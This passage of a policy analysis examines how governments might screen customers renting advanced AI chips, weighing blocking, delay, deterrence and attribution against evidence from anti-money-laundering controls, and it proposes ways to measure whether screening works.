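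Excessive reporting probably harms blocking more than attribution. An official who receives 10,000 reports in a week can't investigate them all in time to stop a customer, but an investigator who already has a suspect's name after an attack can search 10,000 old reports in seconds. For very large clusters, excessive reporting may do little harm to either goal, because a provider with 100 such customers could report all of them.

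Penalties for serving barred customers can also increase refusals. A provider that faces a $50 million penalty may turn away every company with a complicated ownership structure, including many honest ones. A government could reduce both problems by reserving its heaviest penalties for providers that knowingly serve barred customers and imposing smaller ones for honest mistakes and missed reports.

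### One new company under four schemes

The conflicts are easier to see with a single hypothetical customer, a company that registered in Singapore four months ago and wants to rent 1,000 connected B300 chips for six months. That would cost about $31 million at the late-November price. The company offers to pay in advance with money from an investment fund that doesn't disclose its investors. It could be a promising start-up with a private backer or a front for a Chinese developer. If its ultimate parent were in China, an overseas data center would need a license to rent it the chips, because the order could be five times the November rule's limit.

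| Goal of the scheme | What the provider does | What it asks for | What it tells the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Refuses the order and alerts other providers | Proof of who owns the fund | That it can't supply the chips without this proof |
| Cost-raising and delay | Supplies 100 chips, then adds more after monthly reviews | A large deposit and new documents each month | The schedule of reviews |
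| Deterrence | Accepts the order if a director who lives within reach of a court signs for it | A signed statement about the company's ownership | The penalties for lying and the chance of being caught |
| Attribution | Accepts the order immediately | Verified identities and the original source of the payment | As little as possible about what it records |

If the company is a front, the blocking scheme stops it unless it has a convincing forgery or finds another provider. The delay scheme makes it train more slowly. Under the deterrence scheme, it must find a director willing to risk prison, so it may give up. Under the attribution scheme, it gets all the compute it ordered, but investigators may later be able to find out who paid.

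If the start-up is honest, the blocking scheme could ruin it. Monthly reviews would waste its time and money, while signing a statement would take little of either. Under the attribution scheme, the start-up would lose some privacy but get its chips on time.

Deterrence and attribution also require different degrees of secrecy. Deterrence works only if the customer knows that it might be caught, so the provider should advertise its records. Investigators would rather the customer not know which details they can trace, because a customer that knows might avoid leaving them. The government can partly avoid this conflict by announcing that providers keep records without saying exactly what is in them. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by sending imprecise signals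 about its ability to retaliate.

A provider could combine several of these approaches by getting a signed statement, tracing the payment, and supplying 100 chips while it checks the fund. If the fund still refuses to name its investors after three months, the provider has to decide whether to supply the other 900. That decision depends on whether the government cares more about stopping a possible front or finding out who is behind it.

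### What each goal costs

The Department of Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide partly because the department didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

In the high estimate, running and updating the identification programs makes up about 84 percent of the cost. Most of this belongs under attribution, although checking identities can also help with blocking. Processing reports on AI training and reports from foreign resellers accounts for about 9 percent. None of the estimate's seven categories covers business lost to foreign providers or harm to honest customers whom providers refuse. Both result mainly from blocking, so the estimate understates the cost of strict refusal.

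The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the department also greatly underestimated the cost of checking a customer. The department assumed that each check would take 20 minutes and cost about $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each review. But banks' reviews of corporate clients are probably much more thorough than the checks the proposal required for an ordinary cloud account.

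Which figure is right matters much less for large customers than for small ones. A $4,500 review would add about 0.01 percent to the Singapore company's $31 million order. For a hypothetical server that rents for $20 a month, even the department's figure of $39 would use up nearly two months' revenue. Screening the largest customers is therefore cheap for any of the four goals, but identifying hackers who rent a few servers is expensive because providers have to check so many people.

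Expensive checks could also lead to bad reporting. If an investigation costs $500 and a report takes 20 minutes of the same employee's time, the investigation costs about 13 times as much as the report. This ratio is above the limit of eight in the example based on Takáts's model, so no fine would make the provider both investigate properly and report selectively.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include major cloud providers, objected that compliance would take money away from better security. It warned that providers might stop offering free services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. It also cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which had warned that identity checks could expand the market for stolen identities. Buying stolen identities would raise hackers' costs, but it would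 also put more innocent people's names in the records that investigators use.

According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the same committee concluded that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. If so, the checks would probably do little to block attacks, but the records might still help investigators afterwards. CCIA preferred that providers concentrate on detecting and stopping abuse, through the security programs that could have exempted them from the identity checks. This might well prevent more attacks for the same money, but exempt providers might have no verified names for investigators. The government should therefore at least require them to keep payment details and access logs.

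## Can screening succeed when evasion is common?

The skeptic's case against customer screening has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many of the people whom screening targets get around it.
2. A control that many people get around doesn't achieve its purpose.
3. So screening doesn't achieve its purpose.

ITIF came close to this argument in 2024. It described how misusers would lie to pass identity checks, then wrote that the proposed rules "would not be effective in preventing" malicious use of American cloud services.

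Evasion is probably common among hackers who need only a few servers. It may be common among AI developers too, though nobody knows how many barred companies currently rent chips while hiding their identity. The claim that common evasion makes screening fail is much less certain. If most burglars can pick a shop's lock, the lock has mostly failed, but a camera that films nearly all of them may still help the police. Screening that blocks few evaders may likewise help investigators identify them.

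### One hundred would-be misusers

In an invented example, 100 people want to misuse rented chips. Thirty never try because they fear prosecution, 20 try to get access and fail, and 50 succeed. Investigators later identify 15 of the 50.

If everyone who tries makes one attempt, 50 of 70 attempts succeed, an evasion rate of 71 percent. The share of all 100 would-be misusers who get chips is lower, at 50 percent, because 30 never try. The rate per attempt also depends on persistence. If the 20 who failed had applied five times each, and the other 50 had succeeded on their first attempt, only a third of the 150 attempts would have succeeded, even though the same people would have got chips.

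The second premise is roughly right when the goal is blocking. Most of the people who tried to get access succeeded, so a government that wanted to block them all has failed.

The evasion rate doesn't show whether screening delayed anyone. The 50 who got in might have paid double and waited three months, or paid the normal price and started the same afternoon.

Deterrence can raise the evasion rate. Suppose tougher penalties deter 10 of the 20 people whom providers would have refused. Now 60 people try and 50 still succeed, so the evasion rate rises from 71 to 83 percent even though no more people get chips.

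Attribution mostly concerns people who have already evaded the checks, so a high evasion rate alone doesn't mean that attribution has failed. Investigators identified 30 percent of these people, which might be a good or a poor result.

If a scheme had the same evasion rate per attempt but deterred and identified nobody, all 100 people would try and 71 would get in.

| Outcome for 100 would-be misusers | Scheme that also deters and identifies | Scheme that only refuses |
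|---|---|---|
| Never try | 30 | 0 |
| Try and fail | 20 | 29 |
| Get in and are later identified | 15 | 0 |
| Get in and are never identified | 35 | 71 |

Under both schemes, 71 percent of attempts succeed, but the scheme that only refuses customers leaves twice as many unidentified misusers with chips. Comparing the schemes by success rate alone would miss this difference.

The skeptic can fairly reply that 35 unidentified misusers are still a lot. How much that matters depends on the harm each could do. If the danger is fraud, cutting the number from 71 to 35 is worthwhile. If one successful misuser could start a pandemic, the government needs to keep out nearly every misuser, and the second premise is close to true.

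### Five users with 90 percent of the computing power

Counting people gives a student with one server the same weight as a company with 1,000 chips. Suppose five of the 50 people who gained access use 90 percent of the computing power, and the other 45 share the rest equally.

If all five are among the 15 evaders whom investigators identify, the government knows who used about 92 percent of the misused computing power, compared with about 3 percent if none of them is. In both cases, the evasion rate is 71 percent and investigators identify 30 percent of evaders.

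A government that wants to know who is secretly training large models would call the first result a success and the second a failure. One that is mainly looking for hackers might slightly prefer the second, because investigators would have found 15 of the 45 small users instead of 10.

If investigators identified 15 of the 50 at random, they would find one or two of the five on average, and all five only about once in 700 tries. To find all five reliably, they would have to concentrate on large users. Those users have longer contracts and leave more payments and logins to trace, but they can also afford better intermediaries.

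The evasion rate can also be measured as a share of computing power. Suppose the 20 people who failed had wanted, in total, twice as much computing power as the other 50 obtained. Then 71 percent of those who tried got in, but they obtained only a third of the computing power that misusers sought, so screening looks much better at blocking by this measure.

### People who never apply

The government would not see the full table. At best, it would know about the 20 people whom providers refused and the 15 whom investigators identified. Fifteen of those 35 people got in, so the recorded evasion rate would be 43 percent. The scheme that only refuses is worse, but its 29 known cases would all be refusals, so its recorded evasion rate would be zero.

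Nobody has a record of the 30 people who never tried. A provider can't distinguish someone who considered a violation and decided against it from someone who never wanted chips. Surveys won't help much, since few people will admit they would have broken the law.

If those 30 people lost their fear of prosecution and succeeded at the same rate as everyone else, about 21 would get in and nine would be refused. Refusals would rise from 20 to 29, so an agency that counted refusals as successes would report an improvement even though deterrence had collapsed.

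A rise in detected violations is ambiguous too, because the number of cases investigators find depends on both the number of violations and the share they detect. If they found 15 cases last year with a detection rate of 30 percent, there were 50 violations. If they find 30 cases this year, violations may have doubled to 100 with the same detection rate, stayed at 50 with a rate of 60 percent, or fallen to 40 with a rate of 75 percent.

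*The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) makes the same point about the suspicious transactions that banks report. More reports can mean that there is more money laundering, that banks have become better at spotting it, or that better detection has driven launderers away. In the United States, suspicious activity reports grew from just over 60,000 in 1996 to 3.6 million in 2022, according to *Anti-Money Laundering: Opportunities for Improvement* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024). Part of the growth came from requiring more kinds of business to report, but banks also filed far more. Judge and Kashyap couldn't tell from the data how much of the banks' increase came from defensive reporting, extra fraud or better technology.

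Prosecutors have charged 17 people over chip smuggling since early 2025, but that number is similarly hard to interpret because it could reflect more smuggling or more effort to prosecute it.

One way to distinguish a change in evasion from a change in detection effort is to hold the effort constant. If auditors examined 1,000 randomly chosen accounts every year, equally carefully, and the number found to have a false owner fell from 80 to 40, evasion would probably have fallen. Auditors would still need to check whether evaders had become better at hiding false ownership from the audit.

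### The 0.1 percent of criminal money

The best evidence for doubting that screening works comes from banking. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) found that controls on money laundering have an impact of less than 0.1 percent on criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than 100 times what governments recover. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021).

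The calculation is a simple division:

interception rate = criminal money seized or confiscated / estimated criminal proceeds

Pol's figures give $3 billion / $3 trillion, or 0.1 percent. *Ron Pol details his research*, an article about an earlier study, reports rates between 0.1 and 3.3 percent for individual countries. The highest rate was for New Zealand, where the estimate of criminal proceeds left out important kinds of crime. Other estimates are also very low. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC 2011) put the worldwide share at less than 1 percent, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, put the European share at 1.1 percent in 2016.

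Governments know roughly how much they have seized, but they have to guess how much criminals earn. Europol cites a UNODC estimate that crime generated about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6 percent of world output, and warns that some such estimates rest on unclear data and methods. Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and the findings "cannot be definitive". Still, the error would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that authorities intercept very little. If criminals earned only a tenth of what Pol assumes, authorities would be intercepting 1 percent of it.

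The interception rate measures blocking more closely than it measures the other three goals, because seizing money stops a criminal from using it. But it leaves out the most ordinary kind of blocking, in which a bank turns away a drug dealer's cash and the dealer keeps it. The rate also leaves out crimes that people decided not to commit, fees that criminals paid to launderers, and offenders whom investigators identified without finding their money.

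By the same measure, a scheme that deterred 30 of the 100 would-be misusers, refused 20 and identified 15 would have an interception rate of zero if investigators identified those 15 only after their use of the chips had ended.

The article on the earlier study distinguishes a policy's outputs, such as arrests and seizures, from its outcomes, such as less crime. The 15 names are an output, so they would not impress Pol. Defenders sometimes object that the controls target money laundering and not the underlying crime, but Pol asks what the point of the controls would then be.

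This is a good challenge, and it applies to compute. A list of 15 names is useful only if the government can punish those people, keep them from renting compute again or help their victims. But the amount of money seized is also a measure of output. A low interception rate shows that criminals keep nearly all their earnings, not how much crime there would have been without the controls.

### What defenders of bank screening answer

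Judge and Kashyap argue that the amount of money seized can be a misleading measure of how well a system works, because one that deters crime well would leave little to seize, while a useless one might seize large sums because there was so much crime.

Their reply works better against a count of dollars seized than against Pol's percentage. If the controls had cut criminal proceeds from $6 trillion to $3 trillion while authorities kept seizing 0.1 percent, crime would have halved without changing the percentage. So Pol's figure doesn't show whether the controls deterred crime. Judge and Kashyap say that the system performs "abysmally" on this measure, though they have no doubt that it deters some crime compared with having no controls. But most of their evidence is about investigators using bank records, which supports attribution.

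Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) defends the controls differently, arguing that they force criminals into expensive detours, which work like a tax on crime. If launderers charged 10 percent on all of Pol's $3 trillion, that tax would be $300 billion a year, 100 times what authorities intercept.

Nobody has good data on what launderers charge. A research summary published by the Transnational Institute said that, apart from anecdotes, nothing was known about how anti-money-laundering controls affect laundering prices or people's willingness to commit crimes. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. The controls might have raised the price decades ago and kept it there, but that is a guess.

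In Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, Reuter calls the results of the global effort against money laundering "somewhere between disappointing and wretched". Yet his review with Nazzari found evidence that the system helps governments enforce the law against criminal enterprises. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), the American findings they summarize show that reports from banks and casinos frequently support investigations of drug traffickers and human smugglers by adding details or corroborating other evidence.

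Bank screening is the best real evidence against the skeptic's second premise. Criminals evade it on a huge scale, and it has not been shown to deter them or raise their costs, but it still helps investigators.

Compute providers' records may help less than bank records because, as ITIF points out, banks can see the content of the transactions they report. A bank's report can therefore contain evidence of the crime itself, while a cloud provider might have only a name and a bill.

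The banking evidence also mixes evasion by customers with neglect by banks, since launderers have little need to evade a bank that isn't monitoring their transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years, while its program remained adequate on paper.

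Nazzari and Reuter found that major banks have repeatedly failed in their duties, and serving launderers is often profitable. Defenders of screening could say that it has never been properly tried. But renting chips to disguised customers is profitable too, so anyone who expects compute providers to be more diligent than banks should explain why.

### When evasion spoils the other goals

Delay, deterrence and attribution can all survive a high evasion rate, but each has a breaking point.

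Screening fails to delay barred customers when evasion becomes routine. The first customer to find a way around the checks might spend $5 million and several months on it. If a broker then sells the same route to 50 customers, the set-up cost comes to $100,000 each, and the wait shrinks to the time it takes to sign a contract. Recurring costs, such as the broker's margin, last longer, though competition between brokers will push them down. Once barred customers pay and wait about as much as ordinary ones, screening no longer delays them, even if the evasion rate hasn't changed.

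Deterrence fails when courts and regulators punish nobody within their reach, and widespread evasion can cause this by overwhelming them. Suppose investigators can handle 15 cases a year and every case ends in punishment. With 50 evaders, each has a 30 percent chance of being punished. The customer in the earlier worked case would not evade at those odds, because a violation stopped being worthwhile at 16 percent. The 50 evaders presumably have more to gain or less to lose. But with 94 evaders, the chance drops just below 16 percent. That customer and others like it then evade too, which lowers the chance further for everyone.

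A government can avoid this spiral by choosing its targets. If the 50 evaders all depend on five brokers, investigators have enough capacity to pursue every broker. The brokers must also be within legal reach, because fifteen cases against people in countries that won't extradite them would leave the chance of punishment at zero.

Vague promises of leniency can also weaken a threat. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the May 2026 guidance didn't define the "bona fide" data-center operators it reassured. An operator with a doubtful past could easily have decided that it qualified.

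Attribution fails for misusers who move to providers that keep no records. If 40 of the 50 evaders do so and investigators still identify 30 percent of the other 10, they will find three people instead of 15, even though the evasion rate is still 71 percent.

This failure is easy to mistake for an improvement. The most careful misusers will probably leave first, and those who stay are easier to trace. Investigators who once identified 15 of 50 misusers might then identify 5 of the remaining 10. Their success rate would rise from 30 to 50 percent even though they identified two-thirds fewer misusers.

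### What a government could measure

Banking shows what can happen when nobody settles early on how to measure success. In April 2026, more than five decades after the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed rules focused more on outcomes. Michael Levi's *The Data we have, and the Data we need* (2020) found that international evaluations count reports, prosecutions and confiscations, while the effects of prevention are "assumed rather than measured". The Regulatory Review reports that the Government Accountability Office couldn't establish how effective American agencies' joint efforts against illicit finance were, because the agencies had no overall goal and didn't collect or assess the necessary information.

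The lack of a clear goal may be a harder problem than evasion. When Ferwerda and colleagues asked officials around the European Union what their anti-money-laundering policy was for, the answers included fighting drug crime, confiscating assets, stopping tax evasion and complying with international standards. Ferwerda concluded that the goal was too unclear to measure the policy's effectiveness accurately.

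For compute, a government could choose one indicator for each goal.

| Goal | When it fails | What to measure | What exists for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A seller with enough chips accepts barred customers | The share of disguised test customers whom every large provider refuses | No published tests that are widely known |
| Cost-raising and delay | Brokers sell a cheap, routine way in | The extra price and waiting time for a barred customer, every quarter | Published rental prices for China and elsewhere, but not what disguised customers pay |
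| Deterrence | Authorities punish nobody within reach | The share of violations found in random audits that lead to a penalty, and how long this takes | Announcements of charges and penalties, without a reliable count of violations |
| Attribution | Misusers move to providers without records | The share of randomly chosen accounts that investigators can trace to the beneficial owner within 30 days | Lists of some intended remote users, which exporters give to BIS |

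Test customers are probably the easiest check on screening to arrange. Findley and colleagues have already used them to test banks and incorporation firms, and so few companies sell very large clusters that a regulator could test all of them. The results would only show how providers respond to disguises as good as the testers', and a foreign intelligence service might have a better one.

The deterrence indicator measures the threat but not its effect, which an experiment could measure. A regulator could remind a random half of resellers about the penalties and then send test customers to all of them. If 30 percent of the resellers without a reminder accepted the customer, and 20 percent of those with one did, the reminder would have deterred about a third of the resellers who would otherwise have accepted. Findley and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they mentioned the Internal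 Revenue Service (IRS) to some American incorporation firms but not others.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could test attribution by starting with the lists of remote users it receives under the January 2026 rule. It could pick names at random, ask the data center for its records, and see how often the records lead to the real owner. It would also have to look for users missing from the lists, since they are the most likely to be hiding.

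None of these indicators would measure the total number of violations. An amnesty might give a minimum by uncovering violations that authorities had missed. In 2009, the IRS offered reduced penalties to taxpayers who disclosed secret offshore accounts. Judge and Kashyap report that more than 100,000 people used this program and related ones, and paid over $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties.

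The November 2026 rule could produce a similar count, since BIS will know how many data centers have come forward by the February deadline for existing services. The number would be useful because there is no official baseline. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS did not quantify the remote use when it announced the rule. But a low count could mean that there was little remote use to begin with, that the threat deterred it, or that the threat drove it underground.
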